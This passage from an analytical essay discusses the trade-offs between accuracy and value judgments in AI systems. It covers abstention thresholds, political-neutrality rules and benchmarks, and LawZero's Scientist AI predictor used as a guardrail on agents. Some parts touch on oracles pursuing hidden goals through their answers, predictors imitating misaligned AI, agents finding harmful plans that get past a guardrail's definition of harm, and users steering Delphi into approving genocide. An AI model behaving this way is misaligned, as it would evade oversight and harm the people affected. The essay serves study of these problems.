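The check lowered every model's share of right answers, but it also meant that Gemini 3 Pro gave 19 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, against 10 fewer right ones. That is a good trade for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The other three models lost even fewer right answers for each wrong answer avoided.

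The same experiment gives recent evidence on calibration. When the instructions required 75 or 90 per cent confidence, the models abstained more often, but without the check all four scored below zero, which is the score for never answering. A negative score at *t* = 0.75 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right. The four companies have since released stronger models, which may be less overconfident, and SimpleQA's questions are much harder than most of what people ask.

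Somebody still has to choose *t*. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect the real harm of an error, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They would let benchmark makers announce a penalty, even an arbitrary one, and test models at several. This is a sensible test of whether a model can follow a threshold, but it doesn't tell a developer which threshold to use with the public. In the 2026 version, they observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. They report that OpenAI's own guidance only ranks a correct answer above giving no answer, and giving no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty above zero fits that ranking, so the guidance allows almost any value of *t*.

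The best person to set the threshold *t* is usually the one who would suffer from a mistake. Someone practising for a pub quiz may want every guess above 0.5, while someone checking the maximum dose of her own medicine may want nothing below 0.99. Since users rarely state a threshold, developers have to choose a default. A hospital that offers a chatbot to its nurses knows more about the stakes than the developer does and should be able to raise the threshold. Neither the nurses nor the developer would have a good reason to lower it to save time or make the product more popular, because the patients would bear the harm.

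A chatbot could instead give its answer with a probability and let the user decide whether that probability is high enough, as Jeffrey wanted scientists to do. This works well for a single fact, but is harder to do for a longer answer. If a short biography contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36 per cent. A biography with a probability after every claim would be tedious to read, so the developer has to decide which doubts are serious enough to mention and which claims to leave out.

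### Where accuracy and acceptability seem to conflict

A true answer can be dangerous, as when someone asks how to make a nerve agent and the model can produce a correct procedure. The abstention rule doesn't help, because it treats a correct answer as worth a point. Here a correct answer causes the harm, so the more confident the model is, the worse it is to answer. The model can refuse without saying anything false. "I won't help with that" is true, while "I don't know" or a deliberately faulty recipe would be deceptive. Refusing makes the model's answers less complete but not less truthful, though a benchmark that counts refusals as errors would show a loss of accuracy. The conflict is between the interests of the people a misuse could kill and those of the toxicologist who needs the information for her work.

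True generalisations about groups raise a different problem. In the Broward County data, police rearrested a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants. If a chatbot reports this as "Black defendants commit more crimes", it goes beyond the evidence, because the records show only arrests. If it says "Black defendants reoffend", a reader may think this is true of nearly all of them instead of about half. An answer that gave both groups' rates and explained what arrest records leave out would be more accurate and much less objectionable.

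An accurate answer can still be objectionable. If a Black man asks for help with a job application and the chatbot brings up rearrest rates, he can reasonably feel insulted even if the figures are right. The chatbot shouldn't mention them because they have nothing to do with his request. Someone who asks for the figures should get them, because people need such facts to expose unfair treatment, as they did with the health-cost algorithm. This holds whether or not moral encroachment is true of private beliefs, because stating something is an act.

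An answer can also mislead through selection and emphasis. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) warns that bias can appear "even when individual facts are correct". Suppose a user asks how immigration has affected a town, and the chatbot lists nine real drawbacks and one real benefit. If the newcomers pay more in taxes than they cost the town, many readers will form a false belief about its budget. Researchers could detect this by asking readers to estimate the effect, and the answer would be less accurate by a standard that includes what readers come to believe. But if the drawbacks are crowded classrooms and the benefits are livelier streets, no measurement can show how much space each deserves. Many selections are then equally accurate, so accuracy and acceptability don't conflict, but the developer needs a view about what matters to choose among them.

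Some questions have no agreed factual answer. If the evidence is incomplete, as it may be on how a higher minimum wage would affect jobs in one city, a chatbot can give a range of estimates, and later events can show how accurate it was. No record of events could show whether abortion is wrong, even if the question has a true answer, as some philosophers believe. On that question, accuracy applies only to the surrounding facts, such as what each side argues and how many people agree with it. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the company wants its model to try to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Someone has to decide which questions lack that consensus. A balanced debate about whether vaccines cause autism would misrepresent the evidence, so a rule that required equal treatment of both sides on that question would conflict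 with accuracy.

### A government rule on truth and neutrality

The US government has tried to require accuracy and neutrality together. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty when good information is missing or conflicting. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them.

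Supporters can point to the order's main example, an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. Correcting those pictures would make them more accurate and more neutral. The order also applies only to federal purchases, so companies may sell whatever they like to other customers. On this reading, the government is just declining to pay for products that sacrifice truth to a political aim. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump put it more aggressively, saying Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

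Vendors can meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to a model. The principle is therefore less demanding than its name suggests. Like Alexandrova's proposal for research on well-being, it allows value judgments as long as people can see them.

Critics doubt that officials can apply the principle fairly. A commentary from the think tank Brookings raises the question of what being free of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" means in practice. The order's definition of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. But whether employers unconsciously favour some applicants is partly a factual question, which psychologists study. Suppose an official asks a chatbot why health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white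 patients. If there is good evidence that discrimination contributed, truth-seeking requires the chatbot to mention discrimination, but another official could call that answer ideological. A supporter could reasonably reply that the order forbids manipulation but not discussion, though the order doesn't explain how to tell the two apart.

The budget office had to turn the principles into purchasing rules. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their policies. Its version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for their acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They may also ask what the safety filters block and how the model responds to paired prompts on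 political topics, but the guidance sets no score that counts as neutral. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It expires after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise.

Contracts required more precision, so the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared purchasing contracts, drafted a standard clause. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, the March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that AI systems followed the principles, while the June draft required them to ensure it. An industry coalition objected that many contractors supply other companies' models and can't "guarantee model neutrality", as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry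 concerns, comments show* (2026).

GSA then removed most of the neutrality language. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) explains that the final clause requires "reasonable efforts" to make models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and no longer bans partisan judgments. But the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The clause takes effect on October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking still to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

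*'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) collects reactions to the revised clause. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, welcomed the change as a sign of how unworkable the requirement had been. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and worried that officials could use it to reject content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an administration could stretch even the remaining language on accuracy and objectivity to serve a political agenda, though he saw less room for this than before.

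The Pentagon kept both principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memo stating that compliance is mandatory and supplying contract templates that each part of the department can adapt. By late October, a vendor could face an explicit neutrality requirement from the Pentagon but little more than a duty to try to be accurate from GSA. GSA's retreat makes sense if neutrality is harder to write into a contract than accuracy. A contractor can check a model's factual answers against reliable sources but has no comparable source for deciding which opinions are ideological.

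### How developers measure even-handedness

The two best-documented attempts to measure political neutrality come from developers. In one, described in October 2025, OpenAI used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with the questions on each topic written from five political positions, from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another model graded the answers on whether they dismissed the user's view, amplified the user's slant, stated political opinions as the model's own, covered one side more fully, or refused without good reason.

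Scores run from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The worst scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the company says bias is about 30 per cent lower in GPT-5. Charged liberal questions made the models less neutral than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's actual responses showed signs of political bias, but this is partly because people seldom ask politically slanted questions.

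Anthropic published its own test in November, while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). The company gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask for an essay in favour of a Democratic health policy, and the other for one in favour of a Republican policy. A model counts as even-handed if it helps with both in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. The scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

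Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, which invites suspicion because that model was also being graded. GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness verdicts 92 per cent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Agreement between graders doesn't show that they are applying the right standard, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

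Neither Anthropic's test of even-handedness nor OpenAI's test mainly measures whether answers are true. A model that wrote equally persuasive essays for and against a false claim could get full marks on Anthropic's test, which is why the company lists factual accuracy as a separate aim. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several "legitimate viewpoints" exist, so the grader has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate.

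Researchers can also ask the public. Andrew Hall, a political economist at the Stanford Graduate School of Business, and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. Asking the public measures approval, which matters to a company that wants customers across the political spectrum. But people may also trust an answer more because it now leaves out something true that they dislike.

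### Whether training for truth adds a political slant

Accuracy and neutrality might conflict even if developers want both. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during later training. They trained reward models on several popular datasets of true and false statements and found that these models tended to score left-leaning political content higher. Existing open-source reward models, trained on human preferences, already leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further.

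The result doesn't show that the truth leans left. The people who assembled the datasets may have included many facts that are awkward for the right, such as those about climate change, and few that are awkward for the left. The models may also have learned from their pretraining text to associate a careful, factual style with left-leaning writers. Researchers could test the first explanation by training on facts equally awkward for both sides.

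The later findings from OpenAI and Stanford also point to a left-leaning slant in some respects, while Anthropic's test found four models close to even-handed. But these studies tested finished chatbots, which developers had also trained and instructed in other ways, so the results can't isolate the effect of training for truth.

The cause of a model's political slant matters for the executive order, which forbids developers to intentionally encode political judgments. A developer who trained only for truth could obey that rule and still sell a model that leans left. If the slant comes from a one-sided choice of facts, adding the missing ones would make the model both more accurate and more neutral. If the slant remains after the facts are complete and the stylistic associations are gone, the developer could remove it only by making the model less likely to state some claims that the evidence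 supports.

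## Building AI systems that only predict

Developers build values into a chatbot when they decide which answers to reward. Some researchers hope to avoid this with a predictor, an AI system built to estimate what is true or what will happen, not to choose actions. People would supply the values when they used its estimates.

### Probabilities from the system, utilities from people

Decision theory has a formula that seems made for this arrangement. The expected utility of an action is

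the sum over outcomes of P(outcome given action) × U(outcome),

where P is the probability of an outcome if someone takes the action, and U, the outcome's utility, is a number for how good it would be. The best action is the one with the highest total. The system would supply P and people would supply U, much as Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities and leave the values to others.

Suppose a patient can have an operation that cures 90 per cent of people like her and kills the rest, or take a drug that will keep her alive but in pain. She gives a cure a utility of 1, death 0, and life in pain some number *u* in between. The operation's expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and the drug's is *u*. She should take the drug if she rates life in pain at 0.95, and have the operation if she rates it at 0.6. The system can give her the same probabilities in both cases, without any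 estimate of how bad pain is.

Before anyone can use the formula, someone has to list the actions and outcomes. If the list includes only "cured", the patient can't give a lower utility to being cured but losing her voice. Adding that outcome is easy for one operation, but nobody could list every outcome of a new tax law, so someone has to decide which differences are important enough to include.

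### From oracles to Scientist AI

Researchers discussed AI systems that only answer questions, called oracles, well before today's language models. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. People act on an oracle's answers, so an oracle with goals could pursue those goals by choosing what to say.

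*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, discussed getting similar help from language models. Researchers could take a model that predicts text well, give it the opening of a paper by an excellent scientist, and hope for a useful continuation. But if the model predicts that AI systems will write much of the best future research, it may produce what such a system would write, and that system might have dangerous aims.

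*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a predictor designed from the start to have no goals. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero has since published *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), which explains the design without mathematics, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which argues formally that training is unlikely to give the predictor dangerous tendencies. The system is still in development. On July 27, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components.

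The designers think a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. They want Scientist AI to have a great deal of intelligence, little ability to act on the world, and no goals. By their definition, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier trained with log loss therefore has no goal, but one whose training counts one class double does have a preference, as would the clinic's cost-weighted model.

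Log loss has its own weighting of false alarms and misses, but because it is a proper score, the weighting doesn't change the optimum, which is to predict the true probabilities. In practice, training always stops short of that optimum, and the weighting then affects where the errors fall.

### How Scientist AI would work

One of the 2025 proposal's two parts is a world model, which generates theories of cause and effect to explain the data and weights them by Bayes' rule. Theories that take fewer bits to write down get a higher prior. Each extra bit halves the prior, so a theory that needs ten more bits than its rival starts with a prior 1,024 times smaller.

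The second part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well and have equal priors. A new pesticide has a 2 per cent chance of poisoning a river under one theory and no chance under the other. The inference machine should answer 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.01. An ordinary neural network might learn either theory and output 0.02 or 0, since both fit its training data.

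Bengio and colleagues (2025) separate the parts because they think describing how the world works is much easier than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, for example, but playing the game well takes a large neural network. The designers would learn the theories from real data, then use them to generate as many practice examples for the inference machine as they could.

For any question that doesn't assume something impossible, this training has a single best answer, the probability that follows from the prior and the data. More computing brings the system closer to it. The designers think this makes the system safer, because a system with several equally good answers could choose one for its influence on people. But the best answer depends on the prior, which favours shorter theories, and a theory's length depends on the language used to write it. The proposal leaves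 the choice of language open. As with other inductive assumptions, engineers could choose a language because they believe it suits the world, without any moral aim, but two teams that chose different languages would be training their systems towards different answers.

The data also need preparation, because human writing is full of lies, jokes and opinions. The designers would rewrite most claims as records of who made them. If thousands of web pages say that the Earth is flat, the system learns only that they say so. It treats "the Earth is flat" as a separate statement, whose probability it has to infer. A user could then ask whether a claim is true, instead of getting a prediction of what people would write. Bengio and colleagues (2026) describe what this rewriting must achieve but do not give a finished method for it.

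In the newer accounts, a generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and a neutral estimator judges how probable each step is. Fornasiere and colleagues say the generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator judges them neutrally. They compare this to a court that judges the charges the police bring. The comparison suggests a weakness, since a court can't try a case the police never bring. If the generator never suggests that a pesticide might kill bees, a fair assessment of its other suggestions may not reveal the danger.

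To remove incentives to influence outcomes, the designers would never select a version of the system because of what its predictions brought about. Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues (2026) prove that, under their assumptions, the probability of this is at most

*C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. *C* is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that share. The designers argue that the product of *R* and *C* is small, although nobody can calculate either number directly.

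One of their examples is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The chatbot could do the harm in question only if the guardrail wrongly passed 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The real share could be far larger, because a predictor that wrongly treated flattery as harmless might make all 10,000 mistakes for that reason.

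The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes due to poor data, or people who misuse the predictor. A user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what someone with a certain goal would do next, and then doing it. That user would be supplying the utilities, which the division of labour allows. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore use another copy of the system to filter out questions with dangerous answers, and would stop the public from asking how agents would behave. That ban would also prevent a junior nurse from asking what an experienced one would do.

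### Blocking an agent's actions

The designers also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail, a check on what another AI system does. The other system might be an agent that sends emails, moves money or controls machines. When it proposes an action, the guardrail works in three steps:

1. The world model produces plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. The inference machine estimates the probability that the action would break at least one of them.
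3. If the probability is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) say that such decisions would reflect "our risk tolerances". The choice of threshold is one decision that reflects those tolerances, and a low threshold can permit a great deal of harm.

Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously injuring someone. An agent proposes a million actions, each with a probability of 0.00009. Every action passes because 0.00009 is below 0.0001, but even if all the estimates are exactly right, the expected number of injuries is 1,000,000 × 0.00009 = 90. To guarantee at most one expected injury across the million actions, the operator would need a threshold of 1 in 1,000,000, which would block them all.

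Bengio and colleagues (2026) recognise this problem and set one risk limit for each output and another for the whole deployment. They suggest dividing the total risk between outputs or tracking it as it accumulates. If the limit for the deployment were one expected injury, the agent would have to stop after about 11,000 of these actions. But whether 90 injuries are too many depends on what would happen otherwise. If people doing the same work would injure 200, stopping the agent could make things worse.

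### What the estimates leave open

A guardrail can't estimate the risk of harm without a definition of harm. Suppose half the patients with an infection die without treatment and a tenth die with a drug, including 1 in 1,000 treated patients killed by the drug itself. A guardrail that counts any patient death as harm would correctly estimate that the drug cuts the risk from 50% to 10%. Another that counts only deaths caused by treatment would also be correct in estimating the risk at 1 in 1,000, but it would block the drug if its threshold were 1 in 10,000.

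Bengio and colleagues (2026) call the definition of harm a "normative decision" that people should make. Their own rule is based on how much an output would add to the risk of harm compared with withholding it. They assume that withholding is the cautious option. In much of medicine, withholding is itself risky, and they say such cases need separate analysis.

Setting the threshold requires another judgment. By the earlier formula, blocking every action with a probability of harm above 1 in 10,000 minimises expected harm only if letting a harmful action through is 9,999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That might be true if the action is sending an advertisement, but it is hard to believe if the action is sending an ambulance. A single threshold for all actions treats delaying either one as equally bad.

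Even the scale for measuring risk can favour some people. The 2026 paper uses log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of harm. If the designers allow any output that raises the log-odds by less than 0.1, an output can multiply the odds of harm by up to about 1.105. For someone whose risk would otherwise be one in a million, this permits an increase of about one in ten million. For someone whose risk would otherwise be 10 per cent, it permits an increase to about 10.9 per cent, which adds roughly 90,000 times as much risk. The guardrail would therefore allow far more extra deaths among people already in danger. A limit on the added probability would treat the two groups alike, but it might block trivial increases in a hospital or allow a healthy person's tiny risk to multiply many times.

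Designers must also decide how to handle uncertainty in the risk estimate. Suppose the guardrail's best estimate of an action's risk is 0.00005, but limited computing leaves a plausible range from 0.00001 to 0.0005. With a threshold of 0.0001, the action passes on the best estimate but fails at the upper end of the range. Bengio and colleagues (2025) recommend a stricter threshold when the estimate is uncertain. This is sensible if blocking does little harm, but how much stricter the threshold should be depends on what people lose when the guardrail blocks a useful action. Interpreting a safety rule raises the same difficulty. If an action breaks a privacy rule only on a reading to which the system assigns a 1 per cent probability, somebody has to decide whether that reading is likely enough to justify blocking the action.

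The way designers divide computing time among topics affects accuracy, and nobody can correct this by adjusting a threshold later. Bengio and colleagues (2026) require questions about the specified harm to receive at least a minimum weight in training, and leave the amount to the designers. If the average squared error on a topic were 1 divided by the number of days of training it gets, splitting 100 days equally between physical injury and privacy would give an error of 0.02 on each. With 80 days for injury and 20 for privacy, the errors would be 0.0125 and 0.05. People worried about privacy would then get worse predictions than people worried about injury, even though nobody had pushed any answer towards a preferred conclusion. As with hurricane tracks and wind speeds, no data can determine the right split. With unlimited computing, nobody would have to choose, since the system would reach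 the best answer to every question.

### Whether open value judgments are safer than hidden ones

The designers can accept that all these choices involve values, since they never proposed to eliminate values. They argue that people should make the choices openly, outside the predictor. In an ordinary chatbot, training on human ratings mixes judgments about truth, politeness and danger, so nobody can look up how heavily the model weighs a false reassurance against a needless warning. Scientist AI's definition of harm and its threshold would be written down, and a hospital could change the threshold without retraining anything. Bengio and colleagues (2026) require every selection step outside the predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria.

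This is a good reason to prefer their design for the choices it exposes. If the guardrail permits 90 injuries, an auditor can find the threshold that allowed them and ask who chose it. An auditor could also read a record of how the designers divided the training time, but that wouldn't improve the neglected predictions.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) add that the definition of harm needn't be perfect for their purposes, because it affects only the guardrail and their safety analysis. That is reassuring about the predictor but less so about an agent it supervises, because a capable agent may consider thousands of plans and find one that does serious damage of a kind the definition leaves out. The researchers say that a definition that could withstand such a search would arguably solve the problem of aligning AI with human intentions. They don't claim that their theorem makes such agents safe.

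Fornasiere and colleagues also don't defend the value-free ideal for human scientists. They think human interests rightly shape science, and that this influence is part of what makes it responsible. They want a more detached machine because they aren't sure AI can handle such responsibility. One can therefore reject the value-free ideal and still support their project.

### Predicting what people would approve

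People can't write down a utility for every outcome an agent might cause. One shortcut is to predict how people would judge an outcome. "Most Americans would find this acceptable" is a factual claim, and a predictor can estimate its probability without determining whether those Americans are right.

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments. Human raters agreed with about 92 per cent of its answers, but users soon got it to approve of genocide as long as it made everybody happy. Later language models did much better without being built for the task. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios correlated at 0.95 with average human ratings. In 2025 Dillion's team found that Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly above that of the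 philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column.

These results measure agreement and approval, and people can agree on something that is wrong. In 1958, when Gallup first asked Americans about marriage between Black and white people, 4 per cent approved. By 2021, 94 per cent did. A perfect predictor of public approval would have given 0.04 in 1958, and a guardrail that relied on it would have blocked an agent from helping such a couple to marry.

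A developer could instead predict what people would approve of if they were well informed and had thought carefully. Researchers can test parts of this approach by giving people facts and seeing whether they change their minds. But nobody can observe the judgments of perfectly informed people, so nobody can check whether the predictions are calibrated. Someone also has to decide what counts as careful thought. A developer who treats sympathy as a distraction will predict different judgments from one who treats it as a form of insight.

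Scientist AI would separate predictive accuracy from ethical acceptability by recording "torture is wrong" as something a person said. Bengio and colleagues (2026) think this avoids taking sides on whether moral claims can be true, and they say that even if some are true, the system is not guaranteed to find out which. Its estimates of what people would say could inform a decision but would not justify it.

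An accurate prediction of public approval can still be ethically unacceptable. A government that wanted to persecute a minority could ask an AI system which measures the majority would tolerate. The more accurate the answer, the more it would help the government, even though the system had only described public opinion.

### Who should make the remaining choices

Developers could make these choices themselves and publish them. Users and critics could then see, for example, that a guardrail ignores harm to animals, and choose another system or argue for a change. This takes little effort, and the other ways of deciding need the same information. But people can know about a choice without having any power over it. Publishing a delivery robot's risk threshold, for example, does little to protect a pedestrian in its path.

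Letting users set thresholds gives power to people who know their own circumstances. This suits a patient choosing between an operation and a drug, because she will live with the result. It works much less well when other people bear the risk. If a delivery earns a company $5 and an injury costs it $20,000 in insurance, the company gains from any delivery with an injury risk below 5/20,000, or 1 in 4,000. If the victim's loss were fairly valued at $1 million, the limit would be 1 in 200,000. The company has no reason to choose the stricter limit unless the law makes it pay for the whole loss.

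An ethics board could represent people who aren't users. Johnson argues that values enter through choices in a model's design, as well as through the data and the decisions people make with its outputs. If she is right, a board would have to examine the loss function and how training time is divided, as well as the finished product. It could require changes before the designers train the system, which neither a published statement nor a user's threshold can do. But as Douglas said of outside overseers in science, the board would depend on the researchers to point out where things might go wrong. Its members would also bring their own values, and a board appointed by the developer may be reluctant to stop a profitable project.

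Elected bodies have a better claim to decide risks that people can't individually refuse. In *Democratic Values*, S. Andrew Schroeder (2021) argues that when scientists must rely on values, they should generally use those of the public or its representatives, and that this gives people with different values a better reason to trust the results. Governments already set some risk limits. Under American rules for cleaning up polluted sites, for example, the acceptable lifetime cancer risk is generally between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Officials adopted that range through a public process, and a later government can change it.

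Schroeder himself has raised the objection that scientists may have to support policies they strongly disagree with. A more serious worry for a guardrail is that a majority can endorse values that harm a minority, as American opinion in 1958 shows. Excluding unjust values first would require a way to identify them without asking the majority again.

Philosophers once tried to distinguish science from non-science. Those who reject the value-free ideal now need to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influences of values on science, a task Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt (2022) call *The New Demarcation Problem*. They group the proposed answers into several strategies. One looks at which values scientists use, as Schroeder does, and another at what role the values play, as Douglas does. Others look at the consequences, at whether scientists keep to standards that people rely on, or at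 whether the wider research community is organised well enough to correct its members.

These tests can disagree about a guardrail. A legislature might tell designers to spend no training time on harm to immigrants. The instruction would have democratic backing and wouldn't treat a wish as evidence, so it could pass both Schroeder's test and Douglas's. But it would leave immigrants with a less reliable guardrail, a strong objection if one judges by consequences. Democratic endorsement therefore needs limits, such as rights that a majority can't remove and a way for the people affected to challenge a decision.

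With those limits, a legislature could cap the risk that a medical guardrail may impose on anyone, an ethics board could check how the designers define harm and divide the training time, and each patient could choose a stricter threshold for her own treatment. The training is harder to govern because one predictor may serve people in many countries. A hospital in Nairobi can lower its own threshold, but it can't redirect the computing time that designers in Montreal have already spent on other people's questions.
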